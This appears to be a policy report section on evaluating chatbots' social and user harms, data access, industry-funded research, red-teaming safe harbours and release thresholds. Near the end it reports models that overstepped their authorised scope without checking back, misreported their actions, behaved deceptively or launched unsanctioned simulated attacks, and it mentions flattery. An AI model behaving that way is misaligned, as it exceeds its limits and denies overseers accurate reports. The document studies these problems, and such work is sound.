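Even when a law requires an evaluation, whoever carries it out needs access to the model, the records and the participants. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed that model developers lead on evaluating capability, companies that build applications lead on human interaction, and governments and other third parties lead on systemic effects. All of them would share some responsibility for each of these layers.

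Model developers would lead on testing capability because they know most about the model and can change it. Application developers know their product and its users. They may also fine-tune the model (train it further for one purpose) or alter its filters, so they need to repeat some capability tests. Governments are responsible for long-term public safety. Like other outside bodies, they can draw on specialist knowledge of finance, health or the environment. Weidinger and colleagues also see good reasons for independent auditors to test capability, and for outsiders to study users where the stakes are high.

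### Who has the models, records and participants

This is a sensible division of skills, but the organisation with the right skills often lacks access to what it would need to study.

| What an evaluator needs | Who has it | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The developer | Early access on the developer's terms |
| Chat records | The company that runs the chatbot; users have their own chats | Summaries from the company; chats that users donate |
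| Health records | Hospitals and clinics | Case notes that happen to mention a chatbot |
| Employment records | Employers, payroll firms, governments | Payroll data, usually without each worker's use of AI |
| People who have come to harm | Families, doctors, support groups | Small groups of volunteers |

Different organisations hold the records of chatbot use and the records of harm. OpenAI can count the hours somebody spends on ChatGPT but doesn't know whether that person later went to hospital, and the hospital usually doesn't know about the chats. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such notes can show that a problem reached a doctor, but not how many similar patients used chatbots without trouble.

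Governments have the same difficulty when they evaluate AI's effect on jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that occupations exposed to AI also differ in other ways, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work remotely. A statistics office therefore needs data on AI use to do the systemic evaluation that the 2023 proposal assigns to it, and AI companies have much of that data. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* gives selected economists access to usage data. On the application form, OpenAI asks whether a project would need to link that data to outside sources, so the company is at least considering such links.

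Outsiders can evaluate unreleased models only with the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Early access terms* for safety researchers let the company review the researchers' prompts and withdraw access without notice. OpenAI also gives researchers free credits, but only for models that are already public. Anthropic has gone further and is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

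Many AI researchers also want the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the training data. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. Because a company can't recall a leaked copy, this is a strong argument for withholding weights, but it is a weak argument against letting outsiders test a model on the company's own servers.

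### One company with both roles, or thousands of deployers

The 2023 proposal treats developers and application builders as separate, but notes that one organisation often does both jobs. OpenAI builds the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic does the same with Claude. Doing both jobs helps with evaluation. Williams and colleagues could forecast a model's behaviour from past conversations because OpenAI had both the unreleased model and the conversations. But when one company does both, no separate customer tests the model before releasing it to the public. Weidinger and colleagues add that usage data also puts application developers in a key position to study systemic effects. OpenAI therefore has most of the evidence about ChatGPT for two layers and some for the third.

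The opposite problem arises when a model reaches the public through many small products. Suppose that 1,000 apps use the same model, that each has 10,000 users, and that the model contributes to a serious crisis for 1 user in 20,000 each year. There would be about 500 crises a year, but each app would average only one every two years. If the cases were independent, about 600 of the apps would have none in a given year, 300 would have one and 90 would have more than one, so hardly any of the companies running the apps would have reason to suspect the model.

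The developer is better placed to notice the pattern if the apps send their requests through its servers. But it may know little about the users, and its agreements with business customers may limit what it can analyse. If the developer has published the weights, it may receive no records. A shared incident database could collect the 500 cases, as reporting systems do for drug side effects, if small companies recognised and reported them.

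### What people who work on evaluations say

A company with the necessary data may still have little reason to evaluate. To learn why release reports contain so little about social impacts, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

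The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. A university researcher thought companies paid more attention to toxic language because it could damage their reputation and was already part of how they managed risk. An evaluator at a company in France said that designing new frameworks took an enormous amount of time, and somebody at a non-profit said the organisation lacked the staff. Even developers willing to evaluate environmental impact may lack the data, because some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose where their data centres are.

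These accounts are plausible, but ten people are too few to show how common a motive is. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and their interview guide called for showing participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. The interviews covered subjects such as bias and energy use, but not emotional reliance. OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of emotional reliance before any of the laws on companion chatbots took effect. Commercial motives may still have played a part, since a company that expects criticism of its chatbot has a business reason to study the problem.

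### Studies written with the company

Company researchers co-wrote several of the main studies of emotional reliance. MIT and OpenAI designed and ran their four-week trial together, but Phang and colleagues state that in the search of three million conversations, OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers and analysed the platform data, while MIT's advised on the survey questions. No outside team had comparable data, and a university could not have followed 6,000 heavy users for three months without the company. Phang and colleagues list among the method's advantages that data collection is "free for platform owners".

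The arrangement lets OpenAI decide what to study and what to publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how this can distort a field without fraud. A company can withhold unwelcome results, publish results only for the measures that worked, or choose methods that make harm hard to detect. They say they know of no published Facebook research on a failed attempt to reduce harm, although some attempts have presumably failed.

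They also compare statistical standards in research involving Meta. One company study of benefits to well-being accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10 per cent of the time (a p-value below 0.1). In joint research with academics on the 2020 American election, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but it is a problem to apply a strict standard to possible harms and a loose one to benefits.

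The MIT and OpenAI trial has some protection against this because the team registered its research questions before the main study began, so anyone can check whether the paper answers them. The platform analysis is harder to check because outsiders can apply OpenAI's published classifier instructions to different conversations but can't rerun the classifiers on the original ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unwelcome findings about their own chatbots, including OpenAI's finding that heavy use is linked to dependence. This gives some reassurance that the published studies are not advertising, but no evidence about unpublished ones. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED article reporting that four people accused OpenAI of becoming reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy.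 OpenAI says it only expanded the research team's scope.

Social media research is a warning of how industry ties can affect a whole field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Research with such ties was less likely to examine the effects of platform-wide features. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies do name their company authors, so readers at least know about the conflict of interest.

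### Giving researchers access to usage data

Companies have begun to let outsiders choose what to study. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. According to the appendix, Anthropic ran and paid for each analysis, which covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It manually reviewed every group of results before sharing it and audited the shared data for privacy.

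This improves on research in which the company does everything, but the sample limits what a team can study. At the rates Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 conversations would include about 190 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 40 with severe potential for harmful actions. Those are too few to compare, for example, age groups or countries with much confidence. The pilot also left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's app, so it could not help with the problem of the 1,000 small apps.

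OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange offers a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and usage data under a confidentiality agreement. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) promises researchers independence in design and analysis but rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances". Researchers must also coordinate publication with the company, which says this is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and appropriate context. Checking for accidental disclosure of personal data is easy to defend, but a check for "appropriate context" could delay or soften an unwelcome finding without readers of the final paper knowing.

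Users can choose to share their own chats, although privacy is a real concern because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and friends. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses data from a survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to donate conversations, but 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130 people with usable transcripts. The researchers analysed the transcripts on their own computers, so no AI company received the text, and they lightly paraphrased the quotations.

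When people donate their chats, researchers can compare them with the same people's answers about their lives, which most company logs don't allow. But donors are a self-selected group. More than half of those surveyed provided no usable transcript, and people with the most embarrassing or distressing conversations may be the least willing to share them. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommends that companies build donation tools into their products, which would at least reduce the number of people who agree to donate but send only screenshots.

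Chats collected outside the companies can also be used to check what the companies publish. Anka Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform for such data. She says of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it" (Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*).

### Legal protection for testers and for companies

Outsiders can test a released chatbot without the company's help, but the company's software may mistake a researcher who poses as a suicidal teenager for somebody trying to get round the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a developer's terms of service allow it to close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even to sue. Enforcement varies, and the uncertainty discourages testing. Existing legal protections cover research on computer security but not other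 research done in good faith.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which protects people who follow agreed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that it should protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, and that testers should have to show they met the conditions. Without conditions, anyone caught extracting dangerous instructions could claim to be a researcher. Companies would have to spend time telling genuine researchers from impostors, though this burden seems modest. Companies can also publish testing rules and promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law.

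Reuel and colleagues suggest a different safe harbour, for companies that report their own results in good faith. It responds to the fear that a study of harm could be used as evidence in court. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations by four Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

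A safe harbour for companies could lead to more honest reports, but it could also make it harder for injured users to win in court. The Raine family's case relies partly on scores that OpenAI's moderation software allegedly gave to Adam's messages. If a safe harbour kept such records out of court, families would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect a company from penalties for publishing a study while leaving it liable for ignoring what the study found.

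### Templates, grants and public trials

Shared reporting templates are the cheapest remedy. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) credit the standard template for model cards with making developers more likely to report results separately for different groups of people. A template for user studies could include the number of participants, the length of the study, the number of dropouts and the funder. Reuel and colleagues warn that more reporting could encourage superficial compliance and burden small developers most. Studies without funding would still not be carried out.

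Much of the new funding comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million, and an internal panel chose from more than 1,000 applications. The company followed it with $5 million for research on teenagers. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) lists trustworthy findings, favourable or not, among its criteria. Studies of ChatGPT may receive preference, and grantees must report to OpenAI but are only encouraged to publish.

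Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how company funding can bias a field even if every researcher is honest. A company only has to support people whose methods or opinions already suit it, and their careers advance faster than their critics'. Several companies could pay into one fund and let an outside board choose the projects and require publication. Companies would lose control over their money, so they might contribute less, and the board would need members who understand AI but don't depend on the industry.

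Public agencies could also run the studies themselves. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Harvey Wiley, an American government chemist who tested food additives on volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". The experiments took years, and Weidinger and colleagues doubt that Wiley's team could have run them without a central agency. A modern agency could recruit volunteers who agree to share their chats and health records, and follow them as they move between products. This would combine information that companies and hospitals now hold separately. It would be expensive, and the volunteers would not be typical of all users. But the study could continue when a company replaced its model, and the company would have no say over whether the agency published the results.

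## Whether evidence about users and society can decide a release

A public agency could publish a study showing that a chatbot harms its users, and the company could still release the next version unchanged. The study can determine whether that version is released only if someone has set in advance the result that would stop the release. This threshold needs a measure, a limit, a known error rate, and a person or body that must act when a model crosses the limit. A speed limit, for example, has a radar gun, a posted number, an allowance for the gun's errors, and an officer who issues the fine.

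### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies already set thresholds for what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score that reaches one is a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can ask for deeper checks, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

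A score alone does not decide a release, because the group weighs all the available evidence and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The thresholds still affect releases. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed the release, expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before that point, but because it writes the framework itself, it can also loosen it.

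Capabilities suit thresholds because one success is enough to prove them. For example, a single break-in to a well-defended network shows that a model is capable of it. Researchers studying harm to users have to estimate how often it happens, which takes far more observations.

| Evidence | Measure | Limit | Error rate | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Scores on tasks | Set in advance by the developer | Partly known; one test may underestimate the model | The developer's leadership |
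| Trials with users | Questionnaires, beliefs, actions | None in general use | Sampling error is easy to calculate; the step to real use is uncertain | Nobody |
| Records of real use | Share of users or conversations that a classifier flags | None published | Often unpublished | The company, if it chooses |
| Effects on society | Jobs, papers, software flaws | None for a single model | Large, and one model's share is hard to separate | Nobody |

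Evaluations at the user and society levels can therefore measure effects, but most have no set limit for what is acceptable. The British persuasion experiments measured how far a chatbot moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, but nobody has established how many points are too many. A large shift is not always bad either. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention research in which talking to chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

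Error rates are a problem even for tests that only grade replies. OpenAI had clinicians judge GPT-5's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, and they agreed with one another in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. A rule requiring 95 per cent of replies to be acceptable would mean little when two experts disagree on roughly one reply in four. These were difficult conversations, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary ones.

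### The arithmetic of rare harms

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment is a useful example of a rare harm. Suppose a developer wants to check this rate before a release, in a trial with 981 people, the number who completed the MIT and OpenAI trial. If the true rate among them is 0.15 per cent, the developer should expect:

981 × 0.0015 ≈ 1.5 cases

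The trial may easily find none. Each person has a 99.85 per cent chance of not being a case. If the participants are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is a case comes from multiplying that figure by itself 981 times:

0.9985⁹⁸¹ ≈ 0.23

Almost one trial in four would therefore find nothing, even though the harm was as common as on the real platform. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none has to fall to 5 per cent:

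0.9985ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9985 ≈ 2,000 people

Finding one case still leaves the true rate very uncertain. If a trial of 2,000 people finds exactly one, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360.

A developer is more likely to ask whether the new model is safer than the old one. Suppose the new model halves the rate, from 0.15 to 0.075 per cent, and the developer assigns people to the two models at random. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

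n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.0015 and p₂ is 0.00075. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the two models are equally safe, the test will wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so if the rate really has halved, the test will detect it four times in five. The test needs about 31,000 people per group. The developer would then expect about 47 cases with the old model and 23 or 24 with the new one. The gap between two such counts typically varies by about 8 through chance, and the expected gap is 2.8 times that, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

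Paying 62,000 participants $100 each, the amount paid in the MIT and OpenAI trial, would cost $6.2 million. If people dropped out at the same rate as in that trial, the developer would have to enrol about 160,000. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the people who show no real signs, each group would need about 59,000 people instead of 31,000, because the false alarms would hide part of the difference between the groups.

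These calculations count cases but do not show that the chatbot caused them. Randomly assigning users to two models can show that one leads to fewer cases than the other, but not how many cases either model adds. Measuring that would require a group with no chatbot. That group would produce no conversations to search, so researchers would have to question everyone instead.

### Common signs in place of rare outcomes

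Developers can study fewer people if they measure something more common that tends to come before the harm. If 20 per cent of users show an early sign, the same formula gives about 200 people per group to detect a halving of that rate. In the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 23 per cent of participants showed a possible early sign of dependency. Questionnaires also reduce the number of people needed, because every participant has a score. About 400 people per group are enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found for flattery.

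An early sign can stand in for a harm only if it predicts that harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but a large trial found that the drugs increased them. Nobody has yet followed enough chatbot users to show that a higher dependence score in week four makes a crisis more likely in month six. Until somebody does, a threshold based on early signs is a reasonable precaution, but passing it does not prove safety.

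### Comparison with the previous model

A developer can avoid choosing an absolute limit by requiring that a new model do no worse than the one it replaces. Because the same classifier scores both models, some of its errors cancel out in the comparison. The comparison also matches the choice developers usually face, since most users already have the old model and will keep it if the developer holds back the new one.

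The rule still has to name the grader and the model used for comparison. Suppose OpenAI had required its October 2025 update to halve the number of bad replies to difficult conversations. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found reductions of 39 per cent for mental health, 42 per cent for emotional reliance and 52 per cent for self-harm and suicide, so it would have passed in only the last category. OpenAI also used an automated grader to compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, and bad replies fell by more than half in all three categories. The results are compatible because the older models differ, but a company could choose whichever comparison it liked unless it had committed to one beforehand.

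Small increases in harm can also accumulate. If a company accepts each new model as long as harm rises by no more than 5 per cent, ten releases could raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63) without breaking the rule. Medical researchers call the same problem "biocreep" when it arises from requiring each new drug to be only nearly as good as the last. One remedy is to also compare every new model with the same older one, which the company can keep for this purpose after withdrawing it from the public.

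Forecasts of a model's replies could support this kind of rule. Williams and colleagues made predictions for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcomes, and a developer can learn a measure's error rate by checking such predictions against what happens. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. About 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered 5 per cent of those badly, the bad replies would occur at a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages, the lowest the method can be expected to measure.

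### Staged release with a stopping rule

The shortage of participants largely disappears once a popular chatbot is in use. A company could give a new model to 100,000 randomly chosen users and keep another 100,000 on the old one. At a rate of 0.15 per cent, it would expect to flag about 150 people in each group. If the models are equally safe, the counts would typically differ by about 17 by chance. The company could commit to halting the release if the new model's count is at least 50 higher. That rule would stop an equally safe model about once in 500 attempts, and would catch about nine in ten models that raised the rate by half. For ChatGPT, with over 800 million weekly users, the two groups together would make up about one in 4,000 users.

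The company also has to decide in advance how often it will check the results. If it checks five times and applies an ordinary 5 per cent significance test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. Researchers in drug trials therefore require stronger evidence at each check. They also commonly give the interim results to an independent committee, so that the people who want the drug to succeed do not decide whether to continue.

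A stopping rule can limit harm but not prevent it entirely, because it takes effect only after somebody has been harmed. In the example of a model that raises the rate by half, about 75 additional people would have shown signs of attachment by the end. People who just opened the app, unlike users who agreed to take part in a test, would not have accepted that risk. The company also has to measure the right outcome, and OpenAI did not when it tested user approval before the GPT-4o update.

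Time is a harder problem because developers can release new models faster than users form attachments. A rule that covers only the first few days of a release would catch flattery but might miss dependence. Keeping a small group of users on each model after everyone else has moved to a newer one would help.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Researchers test new medicines in a sequence of trials with different purposes. In the first, they typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to look for serious side effects and find a suitable dose. In the next, they test it on up to several hundred patients. The largest trials before approval commonly have 300 to 3,000 patients, and monitoring continues once the drug is on sale.

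Drug trials can also miss rare harms. A side effect that occurs at a rate of 0.15 per cent would produce between four and five cases on average in a trial of 3,000 people, but the same trial would have a 74 per cent chance of missing one that affects 1 patient in 10,000. Regulators approve drugs knowing that some harms will appear later, and they use what they learn from those harms to improve trials. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an American database of incidents with medical devices, where reports of failures linked to patients' race led to new guidelines on who should take part in testing before approval.

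Developers could copy the sequence by requiring a model to pass tests with simulated users, then short experiments with healthy adults, and then a longer trial that includes some people at higher risk, with clinicians watching. This partly answers the objection that no ethics board would approve testing an unfinished model on people in crisis, because the worst models would never reach the later trials.

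Chatbots are harder to test than drugs in two other ways. After approval, patients take the same drug that researchers tested, but a company may update a chatbot every few months. A drug also has a stated purpose, so a regulator can weigh its side effects against a known benefit. A chatbot has many uses, so an evaluator would have to weigh harm to one user, such as dependence, against a benefit to another, such as help with a tax return. Developers could reserve the full sequence for major new models and use smaller trials for updates, but the GPT-4o episode shows that a routine update can also cause harm.

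### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion among the risks that could hold up a release. The highest risk level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and that many of the problems needed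 society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and that the risk was hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the risk of a biological or cyber attack. But Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told them that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

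OpenAI's claim that persuasion is hard to measure is now the weaker part of its case, because the British experiments measured how persuasive 19 models are. The definition of severity is a more serious obstacle, and it affects much more than persuasion. Emotional reliance, for example, develops slowly and harms people one at a time, so it could meet these criteria only if thousands of separate cases were counted together.

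The EU code of practice later made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet that code, describes three levels of capability for cyber attacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Under a general rule in the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but this rule is difficult to apply to manipulation because the framework defines no levels for it.

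Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The level covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and would be likely to cause severe harm as a result. Google has also run experiments with more than 10,000 people to help assess this risk. This is the clearest case of a company using evidence from human participants in a release threshold. However, the definition does not quantify "substantially". Like OpenAI's levels, it also covers only severe harm, so it would not prevent the release of a chatbot that made some of its users lonelier.

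### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done.

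The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a test result can stop a finished product even when that costs the company money. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But the decision was based on tests of the model, not on any finding about harm to users or society.

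Nine days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna despite a reported drop in its emotional reliance score for under-18s. Scoring below the previous model had helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, since hard test cases exaggerate failures and it has not published how far Astra fell short. Without published limits for either test, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a consistent standard.

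OpenAI's more recent documents suggest the same conclusion. Its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", and *Managing frontier AI risk* describes tests and blocking safeguards from training to deployment. *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. All of these methods examine what a model does.

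The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also shows the weakness of comparing each model with the last. On the day OpenAI announced the decision, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore fell short of a model that was already worse than earlier ones by that measure.

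### Capabilities only, users too, or no fixed thresholds

The argument for setting thresholds only for capabilities is strong for rare and disputed outcomes, but much weaker for flattery or early signs of dependence, which a trial of a few hundred people can detect. Its supporters can point out that a developer can test for dangerous capabilities in days, and that waiting for evidence of harm would make no sense when one failure could kill thousands of people. Harm to users is usually smaller in each case and easier to correct after release, and a premature limit could keep a better model from people it would help.

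People who want thresholds for effects on users too reply that a company will not give up a launch over a problem it has only promised to study. They can cite sycophancy before the GPT-4o update as an example. A company could commit to delaying a model if a trial found that people became clearly more dependent on it than on its predecessor, which would not require setting a limit on the rate of suicides or psychosis. Developers might then train models to do well on the trial's questionnaire, as they already do with benchmarks.

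The case for monitoring without fixed thresholds is that nobody can predict much before release. Cars are a precedent. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the American road safety agency's monitoring and enforcement led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. A company can withdraw a chatbot much faster than a car, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. However, withdrawing a chatbot can distress users who have become attached to it, and is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Monitoring also protects people only if the company acts on the warnings.

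All three approaches require someone with the power to stop a release. Jackson argues that a private company should not hold this power, because rivals have every incentive to release their own models while a careful developer waits. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A regulator could remove some of this competitive pressure by applying one rule to every developer, but it would need access to the trials and usage records that companies now hold.

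None of these approaches works well for testing a single model with evidence about society, because users can switch to its rivals. A government could still use such evidence to decide how fast all developers may proceed. For a single model, a stopping rule for harm to its users is more practical. The developer could publish the rule in the model's system card before the release begins, stating how many additional flagged users would halt the release and who outside the company will see the count.
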